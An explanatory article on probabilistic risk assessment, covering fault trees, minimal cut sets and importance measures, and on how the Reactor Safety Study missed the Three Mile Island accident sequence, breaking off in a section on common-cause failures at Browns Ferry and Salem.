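# Dominant cut sets that historical probabilistic risk assessments missed

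## How fault trees, event trees and minimal cut sets work

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a way to estimate how likely a complex system is to have a serious accident. Analysts list how an accident could happen, estimate the likelihood and consequences of each possibility, and add them up. Nuclear regulators, power companies and space agencies use PRA, mostly for accidents too rare for their likelihood to be estimated from past cases. One of its main results is a ranking of combinations of failures, which shows where the risk is greatest and where spending on safety would help most. In several famous accidents, including Three Mile Island in 1979, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, the combination of failures that caused the accident was missing from the ranking, was rated far too unlikely, or was outside the scope of the analysis. Researchers have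 since drawn PRA diagrams for catastrophes caused by AI, where there is no accident record to check them against.

The first full PRA of nuclear power plants was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also known as WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, after Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who led it. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to the study, explains that reactors had not yet run long enough for anyone to estimate rare accidents from experience alone, as an insurer estimates house fires. So the analysts broke the accident into parts for which they had figures, such as the failure rates of pumps, valves and relays, and combined those figures to estimate the likelihood of the whole accident.

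Earlier attempts to combine analyses of individual failures into an overall estimate had failed. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) describes one made in 1953 by General Electric, which ran the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The company's head of statistics there proposed to treat a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, examine each link separately and combine the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures. Its failure data were in the wrong form, its statisticians did not know the reactors and its engineers did not know statistics. Its staff also had trouble imagining all the possible paths to failure, a problem that better data could not solve. The fault tree, which the nuclear industry adopted from the Minuteman missile programme in the 1960s, gave it a better way to keep track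 of how failures combine.

### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree works forward in time from an initiating event, a disturbance that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater. It branches at each safeguard according to whether the safeguard works. For a break in a reactor's cooling pipes, the branchings in the Reactor Safety Study cover whether the reactor shuts down, whether emergency cooling reaches the core, whether other equipment removes radioactivity from the air inside the containment building, and whether the heat gets out before pressure builds up. Four such branchings allow sixteen paths, and analysts remove the ones that make no physical sense. Each remaining path is an accident sequence, and most sequences are so improbable that they add almost nothing to the total. According to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a major task of the study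 was to find the few that dominate.

Event trees come from the decision trees taught in business schools. The study's analysts changed the name because reactor safety systems were largely automatic, so an accident sequence involved few decisions, although operators later made several during the Three Mile Island accident.

A fault tree is used to calculate the probability that a given safeguard fails, by working backward from the failure to its causes. The analyst starts with an unwanted "top event", such as "no emergency water reaches the core", and identifies its possible direct causes, then the possible causes of each of those. Gates connect each event to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all its inputs occur, while the output of an OR gate occurs if any one of them does. The branches end at basic events, which are failures to which the analyst assigns a probability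 without breaking them down further.

*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), the standard manual on the subject, warns that a fault tree does not model everything that can go wrong. It includes only faults that bear on its top event and that the analyst considers credible. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fault tree* glossary entry instead defines a fault tree as identifying "all of the pathways" to a system failure. That definition is wrong, at least for any system of realistic size, because an analyst has to think of the paths and build the tree before applying the algebra.

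### A worked example with two pumps

Suppose a disturbance at a plant requires backup cooling from a system with two pumps. Either pump can provide enough cooling alone, and each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. Both depend on one supply of control power, which fails with probability 0.00001. The top event is the loss of backup cooling.

Write *A* and *B* for the failures of the two pumps and *C* for the failure of the control power. The first pump delivers nothing if *A* or *C* occurs, the second delivers nothing if *B* or *C* occurs, and cooling is lost only if both deliver nothing. In the algebra of fault trees a plus sign means "or" and a dot means "and", so the top event is

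$$T = (A + C)\cdot(B + C) = A\cdot B + A\cdot C + B\cdot C + C$$

Every term on the right is a cut set, a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. Two of them are redundant. If the control power fails, cooling is gone whatever the pumps do, so *A·C* and *B·C* add nothing to *C*, and the expression shrinks to

$$T = A\cdot B + C$$

The two remaining combinations are the minimal cut sets. Each causes the accident, and removing any event from it would leave a set that does not. The order of a cut set is the number of events in it. The failure of both pumps has order two, and the loss of control power has order one, which makes the power supply a single point of failure.

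This simplification also affects the calculated probability. An analyst who calculated the failure probability of each pump line, including its power supply, and then squared it would get about 0.0001002. That result leaves out nearly all of the shared supply's contribution and understates the risk by about 9%.

If the events in a cut set are independent, the probability of the cut set is the product of theirs. The pump pair therefore has probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, against 0.00001 for the control power. To get the probability of the top event, analysts usually just add up the cut sets:

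$$P(T) \approx P(M_1) + P(M_2) + \dots + P(M_k)$$

where the *M*s are the minimal cut sets. This is the rare-event approximation. It counts twice any occasion on which two cut sets occur together, but for rare events the overlap is tiny (here it is one in a billion). Vesely and colleagues put the error at no more than about 10% so long as the total stays below 0.1, and it errs on the high side. Formulas of this sort do go astray when likely events turn up all over the tree. Weglian (2026), in *Cut Set Analysis*, a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, warns of significant double counting once events with probabilities above 0.1 appear in many cut sets, even with the slightly more refined formula that current software uses.

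The total for the two-pump system is 0.00011, and the pump pair contributes about 91% of it. A minimal cut set with a large share of the total is called dominant, so the pair is dominant here, even though a loss of control power alone would also fail the system. A cut set's order, the number of failures it contains, is only a rough guide to its importance. If every part failed about once in a thousand demands, single failures would have a probability of about one in a thousand, pairs one in a million and triples one in a billion. In this system, however, the pumps are so much less reliable than the power supply that both pumps failing is much more likely than the power supply failing. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) makes the broader point that a combination of several likely, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous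 than a single rare mishap.

The probability calculated so far is that of losing cooling once a disturbance has happened. Multiplying it by the frequency of disturbances gives the frequency of cooling failures. With one disturbance every ten years, cooling fails on demand about 0.000011 times a year. When the accident being analysed is severe damage to the reactor core, adding up its frequency over all initiating events gives the core damage frequency, which analysts quote per reactor-year.

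The analyst in this example left out an operator error. In one disturbance in a thousand, an operator wrongly decides that the reactor has enough water and switches off the backup cooling. Analysts call this an error of commission, meaning a harmful action rather than a failure to take a required one. It requires no other failure, so it adds a minimal cut set of order one to the list.

| Minimal cut set | Order | Probability | Share of total, operator omitted | Share of total, operator included |
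|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps fail | 2 | 0.0001 | 91% | 9% |
| Control power fails | 1 | 0.00001 | 9% | 1% |
| Operator switches cooling off | 1 | 0.001 | – | 90% |
| All cut sets | | | total 0.00011 | total 0.00111 |

The total rises about tenfold, and the new event supplies 90% of it. Every probability in the first calculation was correct and still is.

The change in the ranking may matter more to the plant's owner than the change in the total. Halving the pumps' failure probability would cut the first total by 68%. Once the tree includes the operator, the same improvement cuts the risk by only 7%, and the money would be better spent in the control room. Analysts quantify these differences with importance measures. The Fussell-Vesely importance of a failure is the fraction of the risk that involves it, so the first pump's falls from 91% to 9% when the operator is added. Risk achievement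 worth is the factor by which the risk would grow if the failure were certain. In the original tree, loss of control power contributes only 9% of the risk, but the risk would be about nine thousand times higher if that loss were certain, which is a good reason to keep maintaining the control power.

Large omissions happen even in very small systems. Vesely and colleagues describe a workshop exercise in which a pump fills a tank, a pressure switch should stop the pump when the tank is full, and a timer should stop it after sixty seconds if the switch does not. The pump gets its power through a relay. If the relay's contacts stick shut, the pump runs until the tank bursts, whatever the switch and the timer do. The relay accounts for 86% of the probability of a burst, and a defect in the tank itself accounts for nearly all the rest. The most common student mistake was to go straight from the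 burst tank to the pressure switch, which left out the relay. Even if the rest of the tree were correct, their estimate of the burst probability would be about seven times too low.

### Risk as a complete set of scenarios

The definition of risk behind most of this work comes from two American engineers. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, break the question "What is the risk?" into three: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

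$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \dots, N$$

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) criticizes the common shorthand "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent nuisance. The paper also argues that risk depends on what the observer knows. In its example, somebody had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. Not knowing this, the man would have said that reaching in for his letters carried no risk.

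Later versions of the definition explicitly require the set of triplets to be complete, a condition the mailbox example already implies. The National Research Council's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014), an appendix to its inquiry into Fukushima, adds a subscript *c* to the set, for "complete", meaning that it includes all the triplets or at least all the important ones. Summing over an incomplete list gives only the risk from the scenarios on the list and doesn't show how much is missing. Analysts call the resulting doubt completeness uncertainty.

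Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study who says that the true list of scenarios is infinite, that any analysis is finite, and that he worries about the scenarios nobody has thought of. They accept this as a limit of risk analysis but not as a reason not to build reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would have the same gap. They propose adding a category, "other", for every scenario not on the list. They estimate its probability using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and the evidence is that no such accident has happened yet. This category is still used, and TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis*, a course textbook, describes it as common practice.

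A thousand reactor-years without an accident of an unlisted kind would be strong evidence against unlisted accidents that happen once in a hundred reactor-years. But if they happen once in ten thousand reactor-years, there is still about a 90% chance of seeing none in a thousand. For accidents that rare, the estimate for "other" depends mostly on the analyst's prior belief. The estimate also doesn't help in deciding what to fix, because the accidents in that category haven't been identified and so have no cut sets to examine.

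### Four ways to miss a dominant cut set

An analysis can fail to rank a combination at the top, even when it belongs there, in four ways. The two pumps can illustrate all four.

The event may be missing from the tree, like the operator who switches the cooling off, perhaps because nobody thought of it or because somebody did but saw no way to model it. Weglian advises analysts to read through their cut sets for missing items, including single points of failure and manual actions that back up automatic ones. He also advises them to check for symmetry, so that if the first pump appears with a certain valve, a matching cut set contains the second pump. These checks are good for catching slips like the students' relay, but they depend on a reader who already has some idea of what is missing.

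A fault tree can include all the relevant events and still give the wrong probability if the analyst wrongly treats them as independent. Suppose two redundant pumps each fail with probability 0.01. Multiplying these gives 0.0001 for both failing, which assumes that the failure of one pump makes the failure of the other no more likely. That assumption is badly wrong if the same maintenance error disables both. In the extreme case where the second pump always fails with the first, the pair fails with probability 0.01, a hundred times the figure in the tree. The failure of several components from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure. Engineers often allow for it with a "beta factor", roughly the share of a component's failures that also affect the identical components.

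Large trees make this mistake harder to spot. They have more minimal cut sets than a computer can generate, so analysts drop the combinations with the smallest computed probabilities. If three parts each fail once in a thousand demands and their failures are treated as independent, the computed probability that all three fail is one in a billion, which may well be below the cut-off. A shared cause could make that combination one of the most likely routes to the accident, but it would be missing from the list. Vesely and colleagues recognized this danger and recommended a selective search for larger cut sets whose parts share a manufacturer, location or maintenance routine.

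Plant staff may also know about a fault that the analysts leave out of their calculation. Suppose the mechanics have noticed that the pump seals are wearing and that each pump now fails one time in twenty, while the analysts still use 0.01 from a general table. The analysis then ranks the right cut set first but gives it too low a probability. Even if the pumps fail independently, the true total is 0.00251, about 23 times the published one. Some organisations have studied faults without estimating probabilities at all. According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of getting astronauts to the moon and back that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident. The agency relied instead on failure modes and effects analysis, which records what happens when each part fails, and on other non-numerical methods.

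Lastly, analysts can rule a hazard out before they draw anything. The scope of an assessment is the set of hazards, operating states and equipment that it includes. In the nuclear industry, a Level 1 PRA stops at damage to the core, Level 2 continues to the release of radioactive material from the containment, and Level 3 continues to deaths, injuries and economic losses. At each level, analysts choose separately whether to include earthquakes, floods or a reactor that is shut down. They also screen hazards, leaving out those that initially look too rare or too mild, or analysing them in less detail. The Reactor Safety Study examined initiating events in varying depth, with most of the effort on those that seemed to contribute significantly to the risk. Every study has to be selective in this way, but it means that analysts decide which hazards to examine closely based on a first impression.

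In the example, a tree that covers only equipment faults leaves out a flood that disables both pumps. Such a flood is also a common cause, and real accidents often fit more than one of the four descriptions. The Tokyo Electric Power Company's assessments of its Fukushima plants covered only internal events. The National Research Council reports that the company estimated the core damage frequency at full power to be about one in a million per reactor-year, excluding tsunamis.

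## Operator actions in the Reactor Safety Study and at Three Mile Island

In the two-pump example, adding an operator who wrongly switches off the backup cooling raised the calculated risk tenfold. Operators made a similar mistake on 28 March 1979 at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. They cut back the emergency water to a reactor that was leaking coolant, and the accident destroyed the reactor. Four years earlier, the Reactor Safety Study had listed human error among the main contributors to meltdown risk. The most direct evidence on whether the study covered this accident is a letter to Congress from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (1980), an expert panel that advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee's analysts had tried to find the accident on the study's event trees.

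### What the study found

The study's analysts examined two plants in detail. Surry, in Virginia, has pressurized-water reactors designed by Westinghouse. In these reactors, high-pressure water carries heat from the core to steam generators, where a separate supply of water, called feedwater, boils into steam that drives the turbine. Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, has boiling-water reactors, which make steam in the core itself. The analysts then extended their results to the 100 reactors they expected the United States to have by about 1980.

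The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) puts the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, or 1 in 200 per year for 100 reactors. Officials had expected a much lower figure, and one in a million had long been the accepted chance of a major accident. Wellock (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, recounts in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that the Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted nuclear power as well as regulating it, wanted the study partly to reassure the public. He writes that the results were a revelation even to Rasmussen, who led the study.

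The ranking of risks was as unexpected as the total. Safety rules centred on large failures, such as the sudden break of a main cooling pipe, but the study attributed much of the risk to more ordinary problems, including small leaks, human error and common-cause failures. It also drew attention to transients, disturbances such as a loss of feedwater that require the reactor to shut down. Shutting down stops the chain reaction, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the core can melt if nothing carries that heat away.

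The study uncovered one of the dominant sequences at Surry, which analysts call an interfacing-system leak. Pipes run from the high-pressure cooling system through the containment wall to emergency equipment built for low pressure. Check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, protect the low-pressure pipes. If the valves fail, those pipes can burst outside the containment, so that the reactor loses its water and radioactive material bypasses the building meant to hold it.

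The Reactor Safety Study acknowledged that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence, but judged that it was unlikely to have missed one that would significantly change the overall risk. It based this judgment on twenty years of earlier safety analysis and on the physical argument that a large release requires molten fuel and that engineers knew what could melt it. That argument limits the possible end states of an accident, but it does much less to limit the number of sequences that lead to them, and people can create new sequences through their actions.

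### The Lewis Committee's review

Critics attacked the calculations so fiercely that the Commission appointed an outside review group in 1977. The group, known as the Lewis Committee after its chairman, the physicist Harold Lewis, had seven members, including past critics and defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) endorsed the study's method but rejected much of its arithmetic.

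Six months before the accident at Three Mile Island, Lewis and his colleagues called fault trees and event trees sound and urged the Commission to use them more, especially for deciding where to spend its effort. Their example was the check-valve problem, which they described as the main contributor to core melts that the study had uncovered in pressurized-water reactors. Plants with that weakness had already dealt with it. The committee also complained that the Commission was neglecting the study's most useful result, the finding that transients, small leaks and human error were important. Neither the research programme nor the regulators, they wrote, gave these matching priority.

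The Risk Assessment Review Group could not tell whether the Reactor Safety Study's core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small. It blamed sparse data, poor statistics and a weak treatment of common-cause failures. It also found the study so badly organized that outsiders could hardly check it, and the executive summary too reassuring.

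Lewis and colleagues most sharply criticised a calculation for three neighbouring control rods, the devices that stop the chain reaction. The study's analysts started from a failure probability of one in ten thousand for a single rod. If rods fail independently, the chance that all three fail is that figure cubed, or one in a trillion. If one rod failure in a hundred involves all three, the chance is one in a million. The analysts treated these figures as lower and upper bounds, multiplied them and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average of the bounds gives about one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind", and they dismissed the lower bound as absurd. The study's analysts also cubed failure probabilities in this way for people in a control room.

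The committee was less sure about human error, a subject in which none of its members had professional expertise. It was surprised that few reviewers had commented on this part of the study. The specialists it consulted thought the study's estimates were well done, given how little data existed. The committee recognised that operators could make an accident much worse or much better, and that both effects are hard to analyse. It suspected that the study had given operators too little credit for their ability to rescue a plant, as staff had done during the Browns Ferry fire in 1975. It also suspected that the study had missed some sequences in which a human error had serious consequences, though it gave no example.

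The members disagreed about whether the study was complete. Some had what the report calls a "nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". Others pointed out that nobody since 1975 had found a new sequence large enough to double the total. They reasoned that after several hundred reactor-years, precursors of any major accident missing from the study might have begun to appear, and nobody had recognized one apart from Browns Ferry. This argument assumed that engineers would recognize a precursor. But a year before the committee reported, a relief valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators had shut off the emergency water.

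The Commission accepted the review and disowned the study's executive summary early in 1979. Wellock writes in *The Reactor Safety Study*, his short history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, that probabilistic risk assessment was then dead "for two months".

### The accident and its precursor

Babcock & Wilcox designed the reactors at both Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. Like other pressurized-water reactors, they have a pressurizer, a tank of water and steam that controls the pressure in the cooling system. A relief valve on the pressurizer releases steam when the pressure gets too high. If it sticks open, operators can stop the leak from the control room by closing a second valve, the block valve.

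At Three Mile Island the reactor was running at 97% power when both main feedwater pumps stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor rose, and three seconds later the relief valve opened. The reactor shut itself down after about eight seconds. The pressure then fell, but the relief valve stayed open, which turned a routine transient into a small leak. Backup feedwater did not reach the steam generators for eight minutes.

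About two minutes into the accident, the low pressure automatically started high-pressure injection, the emergency system that pumps water into the reactor. As the pressure dropped, steam formed elsewhere in the cooling system and pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the pressurizer gauge showed a rising level even though the reactor was losing water overall. The operators' procedures called for cutting injection when the pressurizer level was high. They stopped one pump after it had run for about two and a half minutes and throttled the other to minimum flow.

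Steam from the open valve went into a collecting tank, whose safety disc burst about fifteen minutes into the accident. The analysts who reconstructed the accident thought the operators should have recognized the stuck valve by then. The operators closed the block valve after 138 minutes.

Most of the Three Mile Island sequence had already occurred at Davis-Besse on 24 September 1977. A false signal in a control system cut off feedwater, and the relief valve opened. It then opened and shut about nine times and stuck open because its control circuit was missing a relay. The emergency pumps started, and after three minutes the operators switched them off. But the operators worked out that the relief valve was open and closed the block valve after 21 minutes. About 11,000 gallons of water had escaped into the containment as steam, which damaged some insulation and dented a ventilation duct.

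| | Davis-Besse, 1977 | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor power | 9% | 97% |
| Previous operation | about one full-power day | three months of commercial service |
| Backup feedwater | one pump working within 46 seconds | none for 8 minutes |
| Start of emergency injection | 2 min 57 s | 2 min 2 s |
| Injection time before operators intervened | 3 min 5 s | 2 min 36 s |
| Time until operators closed the block valve | 21 min | 138 min |

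Davis-Besse's crew had more time to make the diagnosis because their reactor was almost new and running at low power, so its fuel gave off far less decay heat after shutdown. Operators at both plants made the same error of commission by turning off an emergency injection system that was working.

### Looking for the accident on the study's trees

In July 1979 Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, asked the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards what probability the study's methods would have given, in advance, to the incident at Davis-Besse and to another at the Rancho Seco plant in California. The advisory committee invited many institutions to work it out, but none did. It gave the job to three of its research fellows, Abbott, Bickel and Kastenberg, who added the Three Mile Island accident to the analysis.

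The fellows first tried the study's event trees for Surry. The tree for transients represented the Three Mile Island accident as a loss of feedwater followed by a failure of emergency injection. With three losses of feedwater a year and a probability of 0.027 that the operators disable injection, the frequency came to 0.081 per reactor-year, or about once every twelve years at each reactor. This tree did not include a relief valve sticking open. The fellows then tried the tree for small leaks, adding a 1% chance that the valve fails to close. This gave a frequency of 0.00081 per reactor-year for the same accident, a hundred times lower. Neither figure included the operators' failure to close the block valve.

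The results were worse for Davis-Besse. On the transient tree, it was an ordinary loss of feedwater, which happens about three times a year and does not melt the core, so the study's analysts had left that sequence out of their list of dominant ones. Abbott and his colleagues called the results of using the study's trees directly "meaningless" because the trees omitted important features of the accidents.

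The main omission came from a difference between makes of reactor. At Westinghouse plants such as Surry, the relief valve opens only rarely when feedwater fails. At Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, it opened almost every time, whether or not the backup feedwater worked. The valve at Three Mile Island therefore opened several times a year, and each time it could stick. Lewis and his colleagues had already criticized the study for extending its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty.

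The fellows then drew a new event tree for Babcock & Wilcox plants. The branch for Three Mile Island has five factors:

| Factor | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of feedwater per reactor-year | 3 | the study |
| Relief valve in service, not blocked beforehand | 0.5 | telephone survey of plants |
| Relief valve sticks open | 0.03 | Babcock & Wilcox |
| Operators cut emergency injection | 0.3³ = 0.027 | the study's error rate under stress |
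| Operators fail to close the block valve in time | 0.5³ = 0.125 | the fellows' estimate at 15 minutes |

Multiplying them gives

$$3 \times 0.5 \times 0.03 \times 0.3^3 \times 0.5^3 \approx 0.00015$$

per reactor-year, or about once in 6,600 reactor-years. That sounds rare, but it is three times the study's estimate for core melts of every kind. Not every occurrence of this sequence would melt a core, since the outcome depends on how much decay heat the fuel is producing. Even so, a combination with this frequency would have been a strong candidate for the top of the ranking at these plants.

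### Three operators who err independently

The cubes in the last two factors come from the study's rule for a control room with several operators. The rule assumes that the crew fails only if everyone makes the mistake, and that each person errs independently. If one operator has a 30% chance of wrongly cutting injection, the chance that all three do so is 2.7%. Abbott and his colleagues did not fully trust this rule. They pointed out that the shift supervisor has the final word, so the right figure could lie anywhere between the probability for one person and its cube.

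The assumption about the crew greatly affects the result. In the table below, only that assumption changes, and the product of the three equipment factors stays at 0.045. The first row is the fellows' result.

| Assumption about the crew | Injection cut | Block valve left open | Frequency per reactor-year | Compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people err independently | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.00015 | 1 |
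| Two people err independently | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0010 | 7 times |
| The crew acts as one person | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.0068 | 44 times |
| As one person, and the first mistake guarantees the second | 0.3 | 1 | 0.0135 | 89 times |

Independence is hard to defend here because everyone in the room was looking at the same gauge and working from the same procedures. The fellows doubted that cutting injection was an operator error, since the procedure called for it when the pressurizer level was high. The mistake may have been in the procedure, in which case three people following it would all make the same mistake. The last row of the table also has some basis in what happened. A crew that believes the reactor has too much water is not looking for a leak, so the belief that led it to cut injection also makes it less likely to find the open valve.

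The study's rule also fits errors of commission poorly because it counts the crew as successful if at least one person does the right thing. That is reasonable for a forgotten task, because one person who remembers can do it. But one person can also turn off a pump, and then somebody else has to notice and turn it back on. If three operators each had an independent 30% chance of making the mistake, and nobody corrected it, the probability of the error would be 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

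The operating record gives a rough check on both halves of the calculation. In a memorandum attached to the committee's letter, Frank Rowsome of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff estimated that Babcock & Wilcox plants had accumulated about 30 reactor-years of operation before the accident. The equipment factors predict about 1.4 stuck relief valves after losses of feedwater in that time. Rowsome counted two, at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island, which is good agreement for so small a sample.

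The crews cut injection both times. If the chance of that were 2.7% on each occasion, the odds of both crews doing so would be roughly 1 in 1,400. With a 30% chance, they would be about 1 in 11. Two cases are a very small sample, and another staff paper attached to the same letter counts three stuck valves instead of two. But even if the third crew left injection running, two out of three would still be very unlikely at 2.7%. The calculation seems to greatly underestimate operator error, though its equipment estimate looks about right.

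Other equipment figures were less accurate. The committee's survey of newer data showed turbine-driven pumps failing 10 to 100 times as often as the study had assumed. The Commission's staff thought that more accurate failure rates might raise the core-melt estimate about threefold. That increase would be much smaller than the 44-fold change that comes from treating the crew as one person.

Électricité de France, the French state power company, found an even wider range. It told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the study's methods would give the accident a probability of about 3 in 10 million. When its analysts connected the events through operator errors, they got as much as 6 in 1,000, which is 20,000 times higher. The letter does not explain how they made the connection. Their higher figure is close to the 0.0068 in the table, but they may have used a different method,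 and the resemblance may be accidental. Both calculations show that the answer depends heavily on whether the analyst links the operators' mistakes.

### Whether the study foresaw the accident

Wellock's histories present the study favourably because it had identified small leaks and operator error as major contributors to meltdown risk, and Three Mile Island involved both. In his account, the accident restored the credibility of a discredited report, and official inquiries then called for more risk assessment. A Los Alamos paper, *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, likewise found the study's probability for a release of this size consistent with one such accident in about 400 reactor-years. This is weak support for the study's estimate, because one event is consistent with a wide range of underlying rates.

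The categories are also very broad. Small leaks, transients and human error cover much of what can go wrong at a reactor, so a forecast that the next serious accident would involve them was unlikely to be wrong. The operators at Three Mile Island needed the more specific warning that their relief valve opened several times a year, that it would sometimes stick, and that the pressurizer gauge reading would then give them a reason to turn off the water. They could not have learned this from any tree in the study.

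Rowsome wrote that a particular historical accident can have any predicted probability between zero and one, depending on how broadly one defines the class of events that represents it. He thought that the study had identified the right broad class but could not have predicted how often such events would occur at plants of a different make. In his view, an assessment of a Babcock & Wilcox plant could reasonably have found that the relief valve opened too often, and analysts who also reviewed the emergency procedures carefully could have foreseen the danger of an accident like Three Mile Island.

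Rowsome made a similar distinction about Rancho Seco, where a fault in the instruments' power supply cut off feedwater in March 1978. The fault also deprived the operators of most of their readings and delayed the backup feedwater. He expected a risk assessment to reveal that the instruments and the automatic start of the backup pumps depended on the same supply, but not to predict the particular short circuit. It is fair to expect a PRA to identify the dependence that makes a plant vulnerable without predicting the details of how a failure begins.

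By that standard the accident was missing from the study, but Abbott and his colleagues thought analysts of the time could have found it. They wrote that the data, the method and the knowledge of how these plants behaved all existed before 1979, and that only the tree was missing. That is convincing for the relief valve, since the plants' designers knew when it opened, but less convincing for the operators. The study's figure for the failure of high-pressure injection at Surry was 0.0037. The fellows used 0.027, about seven times as much, after two crews had turned the system off.

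An analyst in 1976 would have had little reason to include a branch for operators shutting down a working emergency system. By the end of 1977, the crew at Davis-Besse had done that, which gave analysts a reason to include one. The event damaged some insulation, and on the Reactor Safety Study's transient tree it looked like a routine loss of feedwater. Its importance was easy to see only if someone asked what the same actions would do at full power.

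The favourable verdict is right about the study's general advice, which the Commission had been slow to follow, but the study had not found this accident. Nobody had drawn the tree for Babcock & Wilcox plants, so the study left out a combination that probably belonged near the top of their ranking.

### Why errors of commission are hard to model

An analyst can include failures to act by starting from the plant's procedures and making each required step a basic event, such as "operator fails to open the valve", with its own probability. The list may be long, but it is finite. No such list exists for errors of commission, because operators can start, stop, open or close hundreds of things at any moment, and most of these actions are usually harmless or even correct. For example, cutting injection is correct when the reactor actually has too much water.

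The harm therefore depends on the state of the plant and on what the crew believes about it. To model the action properly, an analyst must work out which faults would produce misleading readings, how the crew would interpret them and what the procedures would then require. The probability of operator error also changes with time. The study's figures for operator failure after a large pipe break fall from 0.9 at five minutes to 0.1 at half an hour and 0.01 several hours later. The fellows put the chance that one person would miss the stuck valve at 0.5 after fifteen minutes and 0.1 after thirty. An event tree with a single yes-or-no branch for the operator cannot easily represent a probability that changes this quickly while the reactor is running out of water.

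A single wrong belief can also lead to several wrong actions. Unless the analyst links these actions, the calculation treats them as independent, and their combined probability may fall below the cut-off for the list of cut sets.

Later experience suggests that this problem goes well beyond the control room. *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002), prepared by a national laboratory in Idaho for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, examined 48 significant events at American plants, nearly all from the 1990s. Human performance had played no role in 11 of them. The other 37 involved 270 human errors in total, with more than one in every event and five or more in half of them.

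Most of these errors were made long before the event and stayed hidden until something else went wrong. These latent errors outnumbered errors made during the response by four to one. Design errors appeared in 81% of the events, maintenance errors in 76% and operations errors in 54%. In 41% of the events, staff had failed to act on bad trends, industry notices or design problems. The empty relay socket at Davis-Besse was a latent error, and it did not affect the operators until the relief valve began to chatter.

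The researchers selected only events that had raised the risk of core damage and had a human contribution, so their percentages do not describe operation in general. They also left out what operators did to help. Crews brought all 37 events safely under control, which supports the Lewis Committee's view that operators rescue plants as well as endanger them.

In seven of the ten most serious events, several human errors had contributed to several basic events in the risk model. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission review advised modellers to pay closer attention to how errors depend on one another. Neglect of this dependence was also the weakness in the cubed error probabilities of 1980. The review also warned that analysts often screen out small errors early, although these errors can affect several systems and become important together once an accident starts.

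Human reliability analysis, the branch of PRA that deals with people, can represent dependence between errors. One of the oldest methods still in use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which dates from the early 1960s and was used by the Reactor Safety Study's analysts. Its handbook, published in 1983, defines five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. At the high level, an error that would have probability *p* on its own has probability (1 + *p*)/2 once a related error has occurred. For three operators who each have a 30% chance of cutting injection, the crew's probability becomes 0.3 × 0.65 × 0.65, or about 0.13 instead of 0.027. Applying the same rule to the block valve raises the frequency for Three Mile Island from 0.00015 to about 0.0016 per reactor-year. Complete dependence, which treats the crew as one person, gives 0.0068. The formula makes the assumption explicit,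 but the analyst still has to choose the level, and here choosing complete rather than high dependence raises the estimate about fourfold.

Another method, A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA), deals more directly with errors of commission. The analyst starts with a dangerous action, such as stopping emergency injection, and searches for circumstances in which a well-trained crew would think it correct. At a Babcock & Wilcox plant, that search could have led to the stuck relief valve, the rising pressurizer level and the procedure's instruction to cut the flow. But someone would first have had to include stopping emergency injection among the actions to examine.

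## Common-cause failures at Browns Ferry and Salem

Redundant machines can fail together, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama disabled most of a reactor's cooling systems at once. In 1983 two circuit breakers at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open, though either one alone could have shut down the reactor.

### The beta factor

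Suppose the two pumps in the earlier example, each of which fails with probability *p* = 0.01, have a beta factor (β) of 0.1. This means that a tenth of each pump's failures come from causes that disable both, and the rest are independent. The probability of losing both pumps is then

$$\beta p + [(1-\beta)p]^2 = 0.001 + 0.009^2 \approx 0.0011$$

Simple multiplication gave 0.0001, about an eleventh of this figure. In the fault tree, the shared cause becomes a new basic event that can cause the loss of cooling by itself.

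| Minimal cut set | Order | Probability | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
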